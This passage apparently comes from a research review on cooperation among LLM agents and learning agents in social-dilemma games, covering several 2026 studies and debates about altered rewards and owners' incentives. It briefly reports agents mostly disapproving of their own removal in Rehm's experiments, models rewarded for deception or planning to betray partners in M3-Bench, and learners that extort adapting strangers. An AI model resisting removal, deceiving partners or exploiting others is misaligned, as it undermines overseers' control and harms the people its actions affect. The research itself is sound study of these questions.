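In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when users send AI assistants to compete for a shared service without letting them talk to each other. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models.

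The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions. Users tended to copy others who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on how many assistants played together. In the table, welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible group total to 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded assistants, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded assistants, groups of 64 |
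|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Some of this difference is built into the games. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 doubles in value and is shared equally by the group. A contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses 0.97 instead of 0.50. Users had also asked the assistants for selfish strategies, so the assistants didn't become selfish by themselves. The risk is that users who copy whichever strategy earns the most will end up asking for selfish ones.

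### A fair share, whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond to incentives at all. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability $p$.

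A player that pays its fair share of 20 keeps 20 when the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. These amounts are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the group should pay nothing when $p$ is lower and pay exactly the target amount when $p$ is higher. At $p = 0$ there is no loss to prevent, so a contribution helps nobody.

The table shows each player's total contribution when all six players were copies of one model. The last three columns come from a version with more neutral wording, in which each player was also told that only its own final payoff mattered.

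| Model | No risk | Average of 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

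Under the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Caution can't explain that, though a very cautious player might contribute at 10 per cent risk. Three of the models could usually say which strategy had the higher payoff, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

Huynh and colleagues also tested single models with five scripted partners. The models played the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186, that response was to pay the fair share. When everyone pays exactly the fair share, one unreliable partner can make the group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round.

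Both studies also simulate agents copying successful ones, but their results for large numbers don't conflict, because they vary different things. Willis and colleagues vary how many agents play together and find that selfish strategies win in large groups. Huynh and colleagues keep groups at six and vary how many agents there are to copy. When the whole population is one group of six, the lowest contributor wins, since whoever contributes least in a group earns the most. In a population of 30, Gemini's fair-share play wins at moderate and high risk, since agents in successful groups can earn more than free riders in other groups.

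### Grading reasons as well as actions

Huynh and colleagues' results show that the same cooperative action can come from a fixed habit or from a calculation. In *M3-Bench*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart by also grading what models write about their decisions. They tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, ranging from one-off choices to group games with hidden information, and separately scored each player's behaviour, stated reasons and messages to others.

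The table compares ordinary models with versions or relatives built for longer reasoning, using the average scores out of 100 on the hardest level.

| Model | Behaviour | Stated reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
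| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The reasoning models gave better reasons but communicated much worse, and their behaviour scores were about the same. The best models beat people on results, but people were more consistent in what they did, thought and said.

The behaviour score can include winning or successful deception as well as cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the stated reasons and was also one of the models tested, so its grades may favour its own style. A model's stated reasons may also not be what led to its decision, so friendly reasons don't prove that it is trustworthy. The grades can still flag a model that cooperates while writing about betraying its partner later.

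### Do stronger models cooperate more?

In GovSim, more capable models did better, at least among the models of 2024. That fits a game where agents mostly need to calculate well and trust each other. Rehm's groups without laws completed all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs when fish were plentiful, more than GPT-4o managed in GovSim, although many of his models were small. The two results are hard to compare, because his agents had to catch 7 fish per round to stay in the game, and the GovSim figure includes the pasture and river versions, which models found harder. Changing the rules can also greatly change the same model's score. GPT-4o groups without a leader never lasted all six rounds in Faulkner and colleagues' version, which has eight agents and unpredictable regrowth.

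The other studies don't show a general improvement. Willis and colleagues compared three small models of about the same age, and the ranking changed from game to game. Gemini's strategies held up best in the public goods game. In the shared-resource game, however, groups of 64 using only its group-minded strategies reached 50 per cent of possible welfare. In Huynh and colleagues' game, models that could identify the better answer often didn't act on it. M3-Bench found that longer reasoning improved explanations more than behaviour, and in OpenSocialJax all eight recent models still stripped their orchards.

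The disagreement is partly about what holds cooperation back. Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight, which a stronger model could fix. But better foresight may change nothing for a model that follows a habit, and it may make a model whose user asks for selfish play a more effective free rider. CoopEval's mechanisms, such as contracts, address selfish play by changing what it leads to. The best evidence on successive generations comes from Piatti and colleagues, who gave the same instructions to four OpenAI models. The share of runs that lasted rose with each successive model, from zero for GPT-3.5 to 53 per cent for GPT-4o. But that comparison ends in 2024 and covers only one kind of dilemma, so it can't show whether newer models have kept improving or whether they would cooperate in games where free riding brings larger rewards.

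### Familiar games and fragile wording

Fisheries, pastures and the Prisoner's Dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise the game and give the approved answer. M3-Bench uses classic games because researchers know how people play them. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt names its game as a collective-risk social dilemma. In another version they removed the name and the moral language, and most models still contributed when there was no risk. So the name didn't trigger the behaviour, but the models could still have recognised the game from its rules.

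The zero-risk game is a useful test of this because it looks like the familiar dilemma but has a different right answer. A model that pays anyway is behaving as if it were playing the textbook version. But it could also be splitting a stated target equally, so the test doesn't prove that the model recognized the dilemma. A stronger test would put the same payoffs into an unfamiliar story, and also change the payoffs in a familiar story so that the usual answer is wrong.

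GovSim's three stories share the same mathematics, yet models did better in the fishing story than in those about sheep or pollution. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing story is simpler because it involves one quantity instead of two. Familiarity could also explain some of the difference.

Other changes in wording had even larger effects. In Rehm's experiments, one added sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. In Huynh and colleagues' game, deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7, and one rewording that kept every rule lowered Grok's from 35.1 to 20.6. Gemini's average stayed at 20.0 in both cases. Testing with a single prompt would have hidden this difference in stability, and the choice of prompt could have changed which model looked most generous.

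## Do these methods solve the dilemma or only change the game?

Prompting a language model to serve the group gives it a different goal from prompting it to care only about its own payoff. Reward sharing and inequity aversion similarly change a reinforcement learner's goal. A game theorist can therefore object that these methods don't solve social dilemmas, because the agents they produce no longer face one.

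### The objection

A situation is a social dilemma only if players gain by defecting. In the river example, an agent that keeps half its reward and shares the rest loses nothing by cleaning, so it has no dilemma to solve. If it then cleans, we learn that an algorithm can find a good action in an easier game, but not how agents with conflicting interests can cooperate. Morri and colleagues argue that giving agents information about each other's rewards also "implicitly introduces additional cooperation into the setting".

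The objection also matters in practice, because each agent has an owner who wants it to collect apples. If the other four agents free ride, an owner who deploys a cleaner gets −2 apples instead of 0. If the others clean, that owner gets 6 instead of 8. A self-interested owner would therefore deploy a free rider in either case, however well a group of altruists would do.

Part of the objection is overstated. Agents with no reason to defect still have to learn what helps the group and how to divide up the work. In SocialJax's Clean Up, agents with fully shared rewards did worse than agents with partly shared rewards. Guilt also leaves part of the dilemma in place, because mutual defection remains stable. But neither point gives an owner a reason to deploy such an agent.

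*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as a field that takes agents' fundamental preferences as given. It treats alignment, or making a machine want what its owner intends, as a separate problem. It calls alignment "vertical" because the owner has priority over the machine, and cooperation "horizontal" because all parties' preferences count. By this division, an agent that gives away apples its owner wanted has an alignment problem, even if it cooperates perfectly with its neighbours.

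But changing the game isn't a fault in itself. Dafoe and colleagues count institutions that alter payoffs among the tools of cooperation, and cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing such institutions is the harder and more important problem. A method should be judged by whether the players would accept the change it makes. Selfish agents can agree to a contract because each expects to gain from it, but an owner has no such reason to accept an altruistic agent.

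### The dilemma between owners

One way to test a method is to score agents by the original rewards and treat the choice of agent as a game between their owners. Suppose two owners each deploy an agent for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Each owner can choose a selfish agent, which always defects, or a cooperative one. The table shows an owner's total reward for two kinds of cooperative agent.

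| Own agent, other owner's agent | Cooperative agent always cooperates | Cooperative agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, cooperative | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperative, selfish | 0 | 9 |
| Selfish, cooperative | 50 | 14 |
| Selfish, selfish | 10 | 10 |

If the cooperative agents cooperate unconditionally, their owners face the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with payoffs ten times larger. If they play tit-for-tat, the owners' choice becomes a Stag Hunt, and an owner does better choosing tit-for-tat if the other owner is more than about 6 per cent likely to choose it too. Owners still have some incentive to deviate, because an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last would earn 32 against tit-for-tat, more than another tit-for-tat agent would.

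Dafoe and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of commitment. A credible promise to cooperate if and only if the partner does would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a promise to cooperate whatever happens doesn't. They add that conditional promises are usually much harder for one party to make alone.

Morri and colleagues' results show what an owner might gain or lose in practice. The table compares two selfish PPO learners with a pair in which one agent always follows the cooperative policy.

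| Game | Average reward in the selfish pair | Cooperative agent's reward | Its selfish partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 7 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The cooperative agent's owner gains only in the Stag Hunt, where the agent's reward also varied widely. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's advice that a designer who controls one agent should make it prosocial in that game but not in others. A selfish owner would do better with the version that punishes defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that version's partner learned to cooperate, and each agent earned a reward of about 3.

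### Motives and norms in human societies

Defenders of these methods can reply that people also cooperate because of motives and norms they didn't choose, so building similar ones into agents is the aim. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this reply. It argues that societies work despite their members' conflicting goals because they have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including a shared sense of what behaviour is appropriate. Among strangers, this sense comes from norms, which exist where people conventionally approve of some behaviour or disapprove of the alternative.

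This account fits some methods better than others. The norm-learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues keep their different tastes in berries and respond to what the group punishes. Training all agents on the group's total reward removes the conflict between their goals instead of managing it. Leibo and colleagues are wary of aiming for shared goals, because one group may end up imposing its values on others.

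They also question whether AI systems need a reward function that spells out what people want. A cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, which is hard to express as a reward. A language model can already make this distinction, so it only needs an instruction to behave as a human janitor would. Such a model may have no selfish "true" reward for a designer to tamper with, which weakens the objection. The objection still applies when a user tells the model to maximise the user's own payoff.

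Norms don't remove the owner's problem either. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can change what is appropriate among strangers only by acting together. An owner whose agent follows a norm that nobody else enforces is therefore no better off than the owner of a lone altruist. Leibo and colleagues also accept that norms can stabilise bad behaviour, so human societies' reliance on norms doesn't show that any particular norm is worth building into an agent.

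### One developer with many agents

A company that runs many agents has more to gain from cooperation. In the river example, each cleaner gives every agent 2 apples and forgoes 4. Suppose a company owns $k$ of the agents and wants to maximize their total apples. Each additional agent it has cleaning changes that total by $2k-4$, so the company breaks even with two agents and gains with three or more, whatever the other owners do.

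In a larger group, the answer depends on how the benefit spreads. Suppose each cleaner provides a fixed total of 10 apples, split among $N$ agents. A company that owns $k$ of them gains $10k/N-4$ apples per cleaner, so cleaning benefits the company only if it owns more than 40 per cent of the agents. When many small companies share a resource, none may own that large a share.

A company above the threshold serves its own interests by training its agents on their combined reward. But the agents may work for different customers, and a customer whose agent does the cleaning gets fewer apples than the rest. The company would have to rotate the cleaning among the agents or compensate that customer.

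The company also has no reason to care about agents it doesn't own. In the Melting Pot contest, teammates cooperated with each other and killed a stranger for its territory. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation can harm those it excludes. They also point out that societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as firms agreeing on prices.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in how much they depend on other people's agents. The table covers the main ones described so far.

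| Method | What it requires | Can one party adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward networks selected for the group's total | Control of every agent's training | No |
| Contracts and mediators | An enforcer and the other parties' consent | No |
| Learning norms from public sanctions | A public record and others who punish the same behaviour | No |
| Gifts and tokens | A way to transfer reward and partners that respond to it | Only with such partners |
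| Reputation and partner choice | Lasting identities and others who act on past behaviour | Only where these exist |
| Reward sharing, guilt and altruistic targets | Other agents' rewards, at least during training | Yes, but selfish partners can often exploit the agent |
| Learned tit-for-tat | A simulator and the partner's reward function | Yes, with two players |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | The full state of the game and the partner's actions | Probably, with two players |
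| Training with varied partners | Only the developer's own agents | Yes |

Needing other agents' rewards is less of an obstacle if a method needs them only during training. A developer can train a whole population in its own simulator, where it sees every reward, and then deploy a single agent. Melting Pot's rules allow this. The harder problem is that the unfamiliar agents it meets after training may have no reason to cooperate.

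Protecting agents from exploitation may also not be enough to make others cooperate. Morri and colleagues describe Jacq and colleagues' 2020 method for "foolproof" cooperation, in which agents communicate fully and see one another's rewards. The method mostly prevented selfish learners from exploiting the agents that used it, but it produced cooperation only when several agents in the game used it.

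The methods that best suit a self-interested owner acting alone rely on reciprocity, and the strongest evidence for them comes from two-player games. In larger groups it is harder to punish a free rider without hurting everyone else, unless the group has contracts.

### Opponent shaping on the same tasks

Opponent shaping avoids the objection about altered rewards, because a shaping agent still tries to maximise its own return. The best comparison with prosocial agents comes from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An agent's advantage is how much better an action turns out for it than it expected. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$, with

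$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far.

Suppose $\beta\gamma = 1$ and helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. The adjusted advantage is $-1+2=1$ when the sum is 1, which makes the agent more likely to help, and $-1-2=-3$ when the sum is −1, which makes it less likely to help. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

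Duque and colleagues prove that the term Advantage Alignment adds disappears when agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so the method leaves the game's equilibria in place. Reward sharing, by contrast, can remove mutual defection as an equilibrium. Advantage Alignment requires no less information than reward sharing, because it also needs the partner's rewards during training.

One of their tests is a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids $p$ for an item it values at $v$, while its partner bids $q$, gets $pv/\max(5,\,p+q)$, where both bids are between 0 and 5. Suppose a greedy agent bids 5 on every item, while a restrained agent bids 5 on the items worth 5 to it and 0 on the rest. Two restrained agents average 2.5 per item, and two greedy agents average 1.5. When a greedy agent meets a restrained one, the greedy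 agent averages 2.75 and the restrained agent 1.25, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but selfish PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a partner that always bid 5. These tests matched agents from separate training runs, so the partners were unfamiliar, but the tests did not use Melting Pot's bots.

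Duque and colleagues also tested agents on Melting Pot's two held-out scenarios for Commons Harvest: Open, in which five copies of the trained agent play with two exploitative bots. On the usual scale from a random agent (0) to an exploiter (1), Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48, an average of 1.63. No other method, including selfish and prosocial agents, averaged more than 0.94.

This is strong evidence that shaping can work outside matrix games, but 1.63 is the best score from ten training runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical run may have scored much lower.

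The winning agents also cooperated in a limited sense. With $\beta=1$, they guarded individual bushes, ate from them with moderate restraint and zapped anyone who came close. With $\beta=2$, agents moved along fixed routes and left some apples on every bush. This gave the highest group return during training, but greedy agents exploited it and it did poorly in the held-out scenarios. With $\beta=0.5$, agents in most runs ate the apples as fast as possible. Like prosocial agents, shaping agents therefore face a trade-off between helping the group and resisting strangers.

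The comparison leaves out inequity aversion, learned reciprocity, norms and contracts. Altmann and colleagues compared token exchange with LIO, a borderline case of shaping, but without held-out scenarios, so the two studies can't show which family of methods works better with unfamiliar agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) picks Advantage Alignment as a candidate for training language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit, citing its performance in complex scenarios and its computational scalability.

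### Cooperation without altered rewards or built-in shaping

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to shape each other without a special algorithm. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and learned only from their own rewards. Each agent played half its episodes with another learner and half with a randomly generated partner whose strategy never changed. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had.

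Across ten random seeds, the learners learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard actor-critic algorithm or a new one that predicts how the game will continue. When they trained only with each other, they learned to defect. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each episode what kind of partner they had, which suggests that having to work this out during play was important for cooperation.

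Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, in which a player defects often enough to earn more than its partner but still makes it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate. They tested the explanation in three steps:

1. Agents trained with the fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy during an episode and adapt to it.
2. New agents trained with a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it.
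3. When two extortionate agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

A self-interested owner could accept this method, because the agent never gives up reward for someone else's benefit. The method also needs no access to other agents' rewards and no model of how they learn. But the second step shows that such an agent may take advantage of a stranger that adapts to it. Weis and colleagues tested the method only in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, not in Melting Pot's scenarios. Extortion may be much harder in Commons Harvest, where an agent has six partners and any of them can eat the apples it leaves to regrow.
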